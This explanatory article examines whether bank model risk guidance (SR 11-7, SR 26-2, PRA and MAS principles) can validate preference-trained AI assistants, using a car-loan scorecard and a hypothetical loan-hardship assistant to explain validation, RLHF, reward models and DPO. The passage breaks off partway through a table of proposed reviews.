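# Can bank model risk guidance judge AI models trained on human preferences?

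## What bank supervisors ask of a model

Banks use quantitative models to estimate, for example, how likely a loan applicant is to default, what a derivative is worth and how much a trading desk could lose in a day. Bank staff rely on these estimates when they lend, set prices and hold capital. Model risk guidance is the set of principles bank supervisors publish on how banks should build, check, use and govern these models. Its core is validation, which means critically assessing whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and what its limits are. A validator is the person or team that does this, with enough independence to be objective.

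Banks have also begun to use AI assistants that answer questions in ordinary language. Their makers train them partly on records of which answers people preferred. People disagree about whether a validator can judge such an assistant by the tests banks use for a credit model, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what those tests are and why banks use them.

### Models, model risk and the reasons for guidance

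For fifteen years, the standard American definition of a model came from SR 11-7, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, issued it in April 2011 jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be qualitative, even an expert's opinion, as long as the output was a quantity.

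In the same text, model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model output. The harm can come from an error in the model or from using a sound model for something it wasn't built to do. For example, a bank might score applicants for $1 million loans with a scorecard built for small-business loans under $250,000.

That last example comes from the OCC. Its *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) reported that examiners had found staff without the training to monitor scorecards, records too poor to track them, and banks that used them on products and regions outside the development data without checking that they worked there. The OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000) extended the warning to models of every kind. It reported that decision makers at several banks had relied on wrong price or exposure estimates, or had read too much into a model's results, and that these mistakes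 had hurt their banks' profits and reputations. Many more banks had escaped large losses only by luck. Managers often mistook a risk estimate for the worst case. A modest change to the assumed volatility of interest rates, which senior managers would seldom check, could also hide a trading loss or a breached limit.

The 2000 bulletin asked banks to have someone independent review the model's logic, compare the model with other models, and compare its predictions with what later happened. SR 11-7 kept the substance, rearranged it and added a great deal on governance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted SR 11-7 in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13.

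### The three components of validation

Under both texts a validator looks at conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

A model is conceptually sound if its design, assumptions, judgements and data selection are justified for its purpose. To assess this, the validator reads the developer's documentation, asks why each variable is included, checks that the data resemble the bank's own customers or markets, and looks for conditions in which the model fails. The validator may change an input slightly to see whether the output moves by a reasonable amount, which is called sensitivity analysis, or enter extreme values to find where the outputs stop making sense.

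Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with the corresponding real-world outcomes. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which the validator compares forecasts with actual results for a period that the developer did not use. Suppose a model predicts that a trading desk will lose more than $10 million on only one day in a hundred. The validator counts the days on which the desk lost more than that and checks whether they come in clusters. The Federal Reserve and OCC did not accept good results on holdout data, which the developer set aside while building the model, as a substitute for back-testing.

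Ongoing monitoring means repeating such checks while the model is in use, because products, customers and markets change. In 2011 the agencies also wanted banks to verify that nobody had altered the code without approval, and to study overrides, which occur when staff set the model's answer aside. If staff override a model often, or if their overrides consistently give better results, the model probably needs rebuilding.

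Each component helps make up for weaknesses in the others. A good record of predictions is evidence about the conditions in which the bank collected it. The 2011 text warns that estimates of risk tend to become too optimistic in calm years, when the data contain little information about what a bad year looks like. For conditions it has not yet met, a bank relies mainly on having a sound reason to expect the model to work. That reason can still be wrong, and the bank finds out by looking at outcomes.

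Validation helps only if someone acts on the faults it finds. The agencies ask for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. In 2011 they said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator should have no stake in the outcome, know both the mathematics and the line of business, and have the authority to stop a model from going into use. The model's developer is an important source of information but cannot be the only one.

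### A credit scorecard, checked

A credit scorecard is the sort of model that supervisors had in mind when they developed these checks. Here is a very small one for car loans, with a single variable and with coefficients chosen for illustration:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −5.3 + 0.04 × *D*

*D* is the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, the percentage of monthly income that goes to debt payments, and *p* is the probability that the applicant defaults within two years. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of default, which is why the model is called "logistic". The model gives a default probability of 2.0% for an applicant with a ratio of 35% and 2.9% for one with a ratio of 45%. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio multiplies the odds of default by about 1.5.

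**Conceptual soundness.** Debt-to-income should predict default because a household that already owes 45% of its income each month has little left over when the car breaks down or someone's hours fall, while a household that owes 15% has a cushion. The validator can question this explanation and look for research on it. The formula also assumes something the explanation doesn't establish, that going from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds of default by the same factor as going from 50% to 60%. The validator can check this by grouping past loans by ratio and seeing whether the log-odds of default rise in a straight line. An applicant with no recorded income has no finite ratio, so the bank needs a rule for that case.

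The OCC noted that developers usually fit a scorecard to applicants from two or three years earlier, and that conditions have probably changed since. The bank also has repayment records only for the loans it made, so it doesn't know how the applicants it turned down would have repaid. If the developer used pooled data from many lenders, the validator has to ask whether those lenders' customers resemble this bank's.

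**Outcomes analysis.** Say the bank makes 10,000 loans. The scorecard predicts that 200 borrowers (2%) will default, but 310 (3.1%) do.

Chance almost certainly doesn't explain the 310 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the number of defaults should vary around 200 with a standard deviation of 14, so 310 is almost eight standard deviations too high. Borrowers do not default quite independently, since one factory closure can cause many of them to default together, so the true standard deviation is larger than 14. With only 200 loans, the bank would have expected four defaults and seen six, a difference too small to support any conclusion.

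Next the validator checks who borrowed, because the 2% may have been a forecast for the customers the bank hoped to attract. The OCC described loan offers that weaker borrowers accepted far more often than the bank had projected, while stronger ones ignored them. Total losses were well above the forecast, even though borrowers at each score behaved almost exactly as the model had predicted. So the validator runs the scorecard again on the 10,000 people who took loans. If it gives 3.1%, the scorecard is fine and the marketing forecast of who would borrow was wrong.

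If it still gives 2%, defaults are too high at given scores, and it matters whether they are too high at every score or only at some. The OCC's bulletin gives an example in which a score of 200 used to mean 60 good accounts for every bad one and now means 30. Higher scores are still safer than lower ones by the same proportion as before, so the model still ranks borrowers correctly, but the rate of bad accounts has about doubled. In the car-loan formula, the bank can correct this kind of shift by changing the constant. Moving it from −5.3 to about −4.85 raises the estimate for an applicant with a 35% ratio from 2.0% to 3.1%. A flatter slope is a worse problem, because borrowers with low ratios now default nearly as often as those with high ones, and the scorecard has lost some of its ability to tell them apart. Even then, the OCC left the decision on a replacement to the bank, which had to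 weigh its tolerance for risk and the losses from bad accounts against the price of a new scorecard.

The validator still has to explain why the prediction was wrong. SR 11-7 offered three possibilities: the model omits something that matters, it has the wrong form, or the difference is random. Unemployment may have risen, for example, and the formula has no term for it. Or many borrowers may also hold variable-rate debt, so that a rise in interest rates hit those with high ratios hardest. Either finding would give the validator evidence with which to re-examine the explanation about household cushions. Before replacing the old scorecard with an adjusted one, the bank should test both against actual defaults to see whether the new one predicts them better.

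**Ongoing monitoring.** A bank may not know for 18 to 24 months whether an accepted applicant was a good risk. Meanwhile, it can track whether the spread of applicants' scores still matches the development data, how many borrowers miss an early payment, and how often loan officers override the score. The FDIC (2024) told its examiners to expect banks to compare actual with expected performance and to act when a scorecard deteriorates.

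The scorecard is easy to validate in one respect, because it estimates the probability of an event that the bank defined in advance and records in its own books. Two validators who look up the same loan will agree on whether it defaulted.

### What changed in April 2026

In SR 26-2, the agencies kept the three components but cut most of the instructions. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists detailed passages that were removed, including those on early-warning measures, override analysis and running old and new models side by side. Banks can still do all of these things.

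For preference-trained models the change that matters most is in the treatment of conceptual soundness.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the validator assesses | "the quality of the model design and construction" | Model design, including key choices, assumptions, qualitative judgements and data selection; construction; developmental testing |
| Theory | Developers should document support for all choices, including "the overall theoretical construction" | Evaluating theoretical construction "may be important for some models" |
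| Standard for the developer's judgement | "consistent with published research and with sound industry practice" | No mention of published research or industry practice |
| Other evidence | Comparison with alternative theories and approaches, as part of the same review | "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be "more practical" for other models |

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists interpretability measures, which show which inputs drive a model's output, and benchmarking, which compares a model with another model, as alternatives to examining theory. The agencies probably wanted alternatives because a validator can explain why one debt ratio matters but nobody can do the same for each of several thousand inputs to a machine-learning model that detects fraud.

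In 2000, benchmarking was a separate procedure alongside the review of a model's logic. In 2011, the agencies placed it mainly under ongoing monitoring and warned that a close match between model and benchmark could give a bank "a false degree of comfort". Benchmarking can now substitute for theory, and the warning is gone. The warning was sound, since two models built on the same data can agree because they share a mistake. Calling benchmarking "more practical" is also a claim about what a validator can manage to do, and leaves open how much the validator learns from it.

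The definitions also narrowed. A model must now be "complex", and mathematical theories are no longer on the list of theories it may apply. Model risk is now the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. The 2011 guidance had no such limit and named damage to a bank's reputation as one of the harms. The Federal Reserve had already announced in June 2025 that its bank examinations would no longer cover reputational risk, according to a note on the web page of its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). For effective challenge, the agencies still want expertise, independence and standing, but they add that a validation's quality depends on how rigorous and effective the review was and is not determined by the validators' place on the bank's organisation chart.

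SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The agencies state that it sets no prescriptive requirements and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. SR 11-7 contained no equivalent statement, as the consultancy Management Solutions points out in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new text to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, and to smaller ones only if they have unusual exposure to model risk. They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or runs itself unsafely because it manages its models badly. The guidance excludes generative AI, though the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promises a request for information on the subject. Whether the guidance can judge a preference-trained model is therefore mostly a question of whether its checks would give a bank the information it needs if the bank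 chose to run them.

### Models that the bank did not build

Many banks buy their models from outside companies and may never see the code, data or methods behind these vendor models. In 2000 the OCC reported that banks that checked the calculations in vendor models often found material errors, contrary to the common belief that such models need no checking because they have "met the market test".

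In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC applied the same principles to vendor models as to a bank's own, with some allowance for what the bank cannot see. Under that guidance, the bank should require evidence from the vendor about how it designed and tested the product and where the product works badly. It should find out what data the vendor used and whether they represent the bank's situation. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the bank relies more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. The bank should also compare the model's output with its own outcomes and have a plan in case the vendor withdraws the product. SR 26-2 covers vendor models more briefly, but in it the Federal Reserve and the other agencies still consider it sound practice to understand a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design and development data.

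### The loan-hardship assistant

A preference-trained model is a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, whose makers shaped its behaviour partly with preference data. Preference data are records of which of two or more answers a rater judged better. For example, a rater might see two replies to the same question about a late payment and mark the second as better. The company then trains the model to produce more replies of the kind raters preferred. The records need not show whether the preferred reply was true, or whether a customer who followed it would have ended up better off.

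A hypothetical bank with $80 billion in assets wants an AI assistant for customers who have trouble paying a loan. In a framework for its examiners, the OCC (2026) named customer service as one use of AI. The bank licenses a preference-trained model from a vendor, and its own staff do none of the training. They write the assistant's instructions, give it the bank's hardship policy to draw on, test it and add it to the bank's app.

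A customer writes that she has lost her job and cannot make next month's payment on a car loan, on which she owes $14,000 at 9% interest. The assistant can explain that the bank offers a two-month deferral, or a longer term with smaller payments, and can pass her request to an employee, who decides whether to grant it. The assistant could still harm her by describing a deferral for which she does not qualify, by leaving out that interest keeps running (about $210 over two months), or by reassuring her so much that she puts off applying until after she has missed the payment.

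With the scorecard, the bank's validator had an argument about household budgets as the reason to expect good predictions, and could test them against defaults with known dates. The validator needs equivalents of both for the AI model. The available evidence is the vendor's documents, a file of trial conversations and, some months later, the customer's payment record. In that record, it is hard to separate the effect of one chat from the effect of the customer finding a new job.

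## How human preferences train a model

The bank's validator needs a reason to expect good answers from the loan-hardship assistant, and that reason has to start with how the vendor trained the underlying model. Training has several stages, and preference data are used only after the model can write fluent text. AI companies publish little about these later stages. One of the fullest public accounts is an old paper about OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes who the raters were, what they did and how OpenAI used their choices.

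### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with pretraining. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The developer repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, puts the text in the training data at more than 10 trillion tokens.

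A pretrained model continues text the way its sources would. If the text is a message from a customer who has lost her job, the most likely continuation may be more of her message, or a stranger's guess from an online forum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives another example of how this can differ from what a developer wants. A developer wants the model to learn about a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to state it as fact half of the time.

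Fine-tuning on example answers closes part of this gap. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. It then trained the model on those answers by the same next-token method. The data set had about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.

Good example answers take skill and time to write. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that it is much easier for both people and AI models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. This is the main practical reason for collecting comparisons.

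### Collecting the comparisons

OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this stage. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers written by OpenAI's models. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The contractors had passed an OpenAI screening test meant to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time.

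The raters worked from written instructions, which matter most where two goals conflict. OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first when it prepared the training data, but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A validator who saw only the grades would not know that the model had been trained to a different standard.

Companies also differ in how they record a choice. Some ask raters which answer is better and by how much, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one. According to Lambert, developers usually reduce the rating to "A" or "B" before training. An answer preferred for being slightly clearer then counts as much as one preferred for avoiding a serious error.

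The reply that wins a comparison can still be wrong, because the rater only judges it against the other replies shown. If both replies to the customer with the car loan leave out that interest keeps accruing, the rater still picks one, and the choice is recorded like any other.

Developers also prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write. They therefore collect data in rounds. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data supplier lasts about six weeks, and a small one costs around $500,000. Developers often discard much of the early data because of poor quality, and a validator would need to examine how they selected the data they kept.

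### Turning choices into scores

The developer then trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single numerical score. OpenAI built its reward model from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that produces the score.

Nobody tells the reward model what the right score is, since the raters supplied only choices. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, then

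P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When the scores are equal, the probability that the rater prefers A is 50%. When A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. A difference of 2 gives about 88%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other answer and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, so training adjusts the parameters most for pairs that the model ranks differently from the rater.

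This is close to how a bank fits a credit scorecard. The Bradley–Terry formula, rearranged, is

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = rA − rB

and the left side is the same log-odds that appeared in the car-loan scorecard. There, the right side was a constant plus a multiple of the debt-to-income ratio. If a reward were just a weighted sum of a few features of an answer, such as its length and the number of dollar figures in it, fitting a reward model would be an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

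Unlike a scorecard, though, a reward model predicts a rater's choice rather than a default. OpenAI's reward model also had 6 billion parameters, while the car-loan formula had two coefficients that a validator could question one at a time.

The reward model also has no equivalent of the scorecard's constant, which a bank can change to correct forecasts that are too low at every score. If a developer adds 5 to every reward, the differences between rewards stay the same, and so do the predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues show that this holds even if the developer adds a different amount for each prompt. A score of 3 on a mortgage question therefore needn't mean a better answer than a score of 2 on a car-loan question. Nor can a bank set a minimum score for acceptable answers without calibrating it against other evidence.

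A validator can check how often the reward model predicts raters' choices. OpenAI split its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the raters they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of the left-out group 70% of the time. The similar rates are decent evidence that the scores did not just reflect a few people's quirks, at least among contractors whom one company had recruited and trained. The bank would still need to know whether the raters' choices favour answers that help its customers.

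### Training the policy

The language model that produces the answers is called the policy. In the last stage of the classic sequence, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this stage reinforcement learning, and they call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, with no new human labels.

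If the developer simply maximised the score, the policy could drift to strange answers that score well for bad reasons, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones raters compared. So the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the one fine-tuned on example answers. For each prompt, the policy is trained to maximise the average, over its own answers *y*, of

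*r*(*y*) − β × ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the policy gives answer *y*, π₀(*y*) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as before receives a penalty of 2.3 × β.

This problem has an exact solution, which researchers had derived before Rafailov and colleagues put it to new use. The expression above equals −β times the logarithm of π(*y*) divided by π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β). Rescale the terms π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) so that they add up to 1, and they become a set of probabilities too. The average log-ratio between two sets of probabilities is never below zero, and reaches zero only when the sets are identical. So the best policy is

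π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(*r*/β).

In a simplified version of the car loan example, the model can give the customer only two replies. One explains the deferral and adds that interest will build up. The other is warmer but leaves out the interest. The starting model gives the warmer reply 40% of the time. Raters prefer it 73% of the time, so its score is 1 higher than the other reply's.

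| β | Factor by which the odds of the warmer reply rise | Share of customers who get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.1 | 42% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 99% |

About one rater in four preferred the reply that mentions the interest, but with β at 0.2, only one customer in a hundred would get it. The preference data is the same in every row, so the developer's choice of β decides whether a moderate majority among raters becomes a slight tendency in the model's behaviour or a nearly uniform one.

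Real training only approaches this solution, because the developer works with a sample of answers and eventually stops. OpenAI also mixed in some of the original pretraining text at this stage, after finding that RLHF alone made the model worse on several public tests of reading and translation.

Ouyang and colleagues found that, after the whole training sequence, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the pretrained model behind it, 85% of the time. In tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, as the hardship assistant's should on the bank's policy, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. GPT-3 had been trained on neither example answers nor comparisons, so the improvement can't be credited to the preference data alone. The drop also doesn't show that the error rate is low enough, since InstructGPT models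 still made things up about one time in five.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets from comparisons to a policy in one step. Rafailov and colleagues took the solution above and solved it for the reward:

*r*(*y*) = β × ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) + β × ln *Z*

*Z* is hard to calculate because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so *Z* cancels. This leaves a formula for the probability that a rater prefers A, based only on how much more or less likely A and B have become since the start of training. The developer can then adjust the policy directly to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

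The two-reply example shows that the formulas are consistent. With β at 1, the probability of the warmer reply rose from 40% to 64.4%, and that of the other fell from 60% to 35.6%. The natural logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.48 and −0.52. They differ by 1, the same as the score difference that training started from.

In experiments on controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the reinforcement learning it replaced. It is simpler to run because the policy doesn't have to write new answers during training. But it has no separate reward model for a validator to inspect, so the vendor can't report that model's predictions. Anyone with the probabilities from both the starting and the finished model could still work out the implied scores. DPO also still uses the Bradley–Terry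 formula and β, so any problems with their assumptions affect it too.

### Raters that are language models

A developer can also have a language model compare the answers. The developer gives the model the prompt, two answers and a written description of what makes an answer good, then records which answer the model picks. These comparisons go into the same formula as human ones. People still supply the standard, but by writing the description instead of judging thousands of pairs.

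Anthropic does a version of this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models. According to Anthropic's introductory post, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including example answers and rankings of possible responses.

A validator can read a document like this, which isn't practical with a large set of comparisons. But Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always adhere to it, so a validator should treat it much as an auditor treats a staff manual, only as evidence of what the firm wanted. Askell and colleagues generally favour good judgement over strict rules, and they accept that this comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". They would keep firm rules for cases where errors are serious enough.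 A bank might well want such a rule for disclosing interest on a deferred loan, and would probably have to add it to the assistant's instructions itself.

Lambert states that the balance between human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown, and that many teams new to the method skip human data altogether.

### Rubrics and automatic checks

Since about 2025, developers have combined preference data with other kinds of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists verifiable rewards and rubrics alongside human feedback. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution to a mathematics problem or running code the model wrote. A rubric breaks quality down into written criteria. An LLM judge, a language model that grades answers, assesses the answer against each criterion, and the developer combines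 the results into one score.

The hardship assistant could use each kind of training. A program can check any interest figure in a reply. A rubric can cover whether the reply mentions that interest keeps accruing and whether it offers only options that the bank's policy allows. It is harder to write criteria for whether the reply is kind enough to someone who has just lost her job, so a developer may still rely on comparisons for that. The weights given to these scores also matter, because the wrong ones can let a reply make up for inaccuracy with good tone.

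*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference-based reward models work for almost any task but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check. Verifiable rewards are the most familiar kind to validators because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but they cover only part of what a bank's customers ask about.

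Some developers have moved a long way from the classic sequence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese company's model, describes rule-based checks for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model and had the policy grade answers itself against rubrics, using only a small set of human annotations. The company trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match their output probabilities, weighting each specialist.

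In that design, one network both writes the answers and grades them. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring robust. It may, but an error in what the network has learned about loan deferrals could then affect both the answer and its grade, and only the rubric or the human annotations could correct it within the loop. The term "preference-trained" also fits such a model only loosely. It still fits others, such as Claude Opus 5, for which Anthropic lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training data.

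So when the assistant leaves out the interest, the cause could be the pretraining text, the example answers, the raters' choices, a rubric that didn't cover interest, or the bank's own instructions. A validator who examined only the preference data could find no faults in it and still not know why the assistant left out the interest.

### The choices a validator would have to find documented

To assess conceptual soundness, a validator has to know what the developer chose and why. For preference training, that record is usually out of reach. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, observed that finished language models got heavy scrutiny while developers rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously. In a more recent lecture, Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls the link from preference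 data to behaviour largely unaudited. A vendor that wanted to give a bank a full account would have to cover at least these points:

- Who the raters were, how the vendor selected and trained them, and whether any of them knew consumer lending. If a language model did the rating, the vendor should name the model and version.
- The full instructions to raters, including which goal came first when helpfulness and accuracy conflicted. Outsiders normally never see these. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and later removed them.
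- The comparison format: pairs or longer rankings, the number of points on the scale, whether raters could declare a tie, which models wrote the answers, and what data the vendor threw away.
- The formula that turned choices into scores or directly into a policy, with the vendor's grounds for thinking that raters' choices fit it.
- The value of β, the starting model from which the penalty measures distance, and the typical spread of scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the number means little by itself.
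- The stopping point and the measure that decided it. In the example-answer stage, OpenAI's model began to overfit after one pass through the data by the usual statistical test, but OpenAI made 16 passes because both the reward model's scores and raters' preferences kept improving. That may have been the right decision, but the reward model that helped to justify it was itself part of the training.
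- Any rubrics, written principles and automatic checks, and how much weight each had beside the preference data.

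## The view that existing guidance already covers these models

Many supervisors and bankers think that model risk guidance already covers models trained on human preferences, and that validators need new tests rather than new principles. They reason that a vendor documenting its preference training would be answering questions validators already ask about other models. For example, a validator who asks who the raters were wants to know whether the data suit the model's purpose, which validators have asked about credit scorecards for decades.

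Supporters of this view start from the generality of the guidance's principles. A supervisor can expect a bank to justify a model's design whether the model is a formula with two coefficients or a network with billions of parameters. Validators already had to adapt when banks adopted machine-learning models for fraud. They relied more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models, but they were still trying to find out whether the design made sense.

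Rules about a particular technology also go out of date quickly. Suppose a supervisor had written rules for reward models in 2022. A year later, DPO let developers train without a separate reward model, and by 2026 DeepSeek had the model being trained grade its own answers. A general expectation that the bank can justify the training method would have covered all three approaches.

Many of the problems banks have with models have little to do with mathematics. A bank that lets an assistant built for car-loan hardship answer mortgage questions makes the same mistake as banks that used scorecards on products outside the development data. Existing guidance already makes someone responsible for noticing this mistake and gives them the authority to stop it. A separate regime would have to set up that responsibility and authority again, and banks would have to decide which regime covered a product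 that combines a language model with an ordinary interest calculator.

### Supervisors that apply their principles to all models

The UK has gone furthest in this direction. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles in its statement *SS1/23* (2023). They deal with identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the remaining risk. The statement covers vendor models as well as a bank's own, "regardless of technology". It took effect in May 2024, but only for firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The PRA had updated the statement by August 2026, according to its rulebook entry, so the current wording may differ.

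The UK definition of a model suits a language model better than the American one. Under SR 11-7, a model's output had to be a quantity, and a reply to a customer isn't one. In *PS6/23* (2023), its response to comments on the draft principles, the PRA explains that it included qualitative output to cover recommendation systems and other AI. It adds that regulators in several other countries had also widened their definitions.

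The PRA had also asked whether the draft principles missed anything about AI. Only 11 of the 26 respondents answered. They broadly agreed that the principles were sufficient, but wanted more care taken in explaining outputs and monitoring models that change often. This is weak support for applying the principles to a chat assistant. The consultation opened in mid-2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and respondents were probably thinking of credit or fraud models.

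Later discussions also support this view. In a letter to three government ministers on 1 April 2026, Breeden and Woods (2026), both deputy governors of the Bank of England, called the principles "technology-agnostic and outcomes-focussed". They reported on three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, where most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Complying with new rules costs firms money, so this is weak evidence that the existing principles are enough. Still, if banks had found it impossible to apply the principles to AI, they would have had a reason to ask for help. Breeden and Woods planned to build on the principles during 2026 and were keeping under review whether AI needed further guardrails.

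The PRA went into more detail in two separate sessions with chief risk officers. According to the PRA (2025), 21 firms took part, on 20 and 22 October 2025. The slides, the PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), take existing principles and describe where machine learning strains them:

- Banks often test models on clean, well-curated data and then use them in noisy or hostile conditions, so the test results are too optimistic. Holding back part of the data for testing doesn't help if the whole sample is unrepresentative.
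- A model that recalibrates itself can drift a long way through small changes, none of which would trigger a review. The PRA suggested tracking the cumulative change.
- Checking such a model every six months may not be enough. Because performance can fall abruptly, a bank should consider having an approved fallback model ready and, in extreme cases, a kill switch.
- A simpler technique may be the better choice where AI improves performance only a little.

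Most of this applies to the hardship assistant. A vendor's language model doesn't normally recalibrate itself during a conversation, but the vendor may replace it with a new version, and the bank's test results would then come from a model that no longer answers its customers.

The slides on explainability are harder to reconcile with this view. Banks commonly use tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. PRA researchers compared the tools' rankings of inputs with a known ranking and concluded that the tools are likely to mislead. The tools assume that inputs are independent, or at least uncorrelated, which is rarely true of bank data and even less true of the words in a sentence. Yet the US agencies offer interpretability measures in SR 26-2 as one of two alternatives to theory. A validator who relied on them to show that a language model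 is conceptually sound would be using a method that the UK supervisor distrusts even for ordinary machine learning.

The PRA did not mention generative AI or language models in the slides, and it ended by asking the firms whether their existing policies were sufficient. So the PRA extended its principles to machine learning in some detail at the roundtables, but the equivalent work for preference-trained models remains to be done.

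Canada and Singapore have also chosen broad principles, but each wrote new text. Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published a revised Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline counts AI and machine-learning methods as models and applies to insurers as well as banks.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines specifically on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's regulation tracker entry, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations: clear accountability, management of risk across the AI life cycle, control of third-party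 AI, and effort in proportion to risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that an institution answers for the AI in its services even if another company developed or runs it.

Banks in Singapore have until October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and until October 2028 to meet those on life-cycle controls, which matter most to a validator. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on whether AI agents need additional guidance. The guidelines are good evidence that one set of principles can cover both a scorecard built with machine learning and a chat assistant, but weaker evidence that the older guidance was enough, since MAS decided to write a new document.

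### Eleven reviews for a generative model

If the principles need only new tests, those tests have to be specified. The most detailed attempt is *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), by seven employees of the US bank Wells Fargo writing in their own names. It uses the components of SR 11-7 to develop six reviews for conceptual soundness and five for outcomes analysis. SR 11-7 is no longer in force, but SR 26-2 has the same components. The table adds an example of what each review could involve for the hardship assistant.

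| Review | What the validator examines | Example for the hardship assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Conceptual soundness** | | |
| 1. Literature | Known strengths and weaknesses of the underlying model, and the reasons for choosing it | Published tests of its accuracy on consumer-finance questions |
| 2. Data quality | Private data and leaks, whether test samples represent the users, quality of example answers | Whether the trial chats include customers already in arrears |
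| 3. Specification | Reasons for the prompts, any fine-tuning and the settings that control randomness | Why the bank's instructions mention interest only once |
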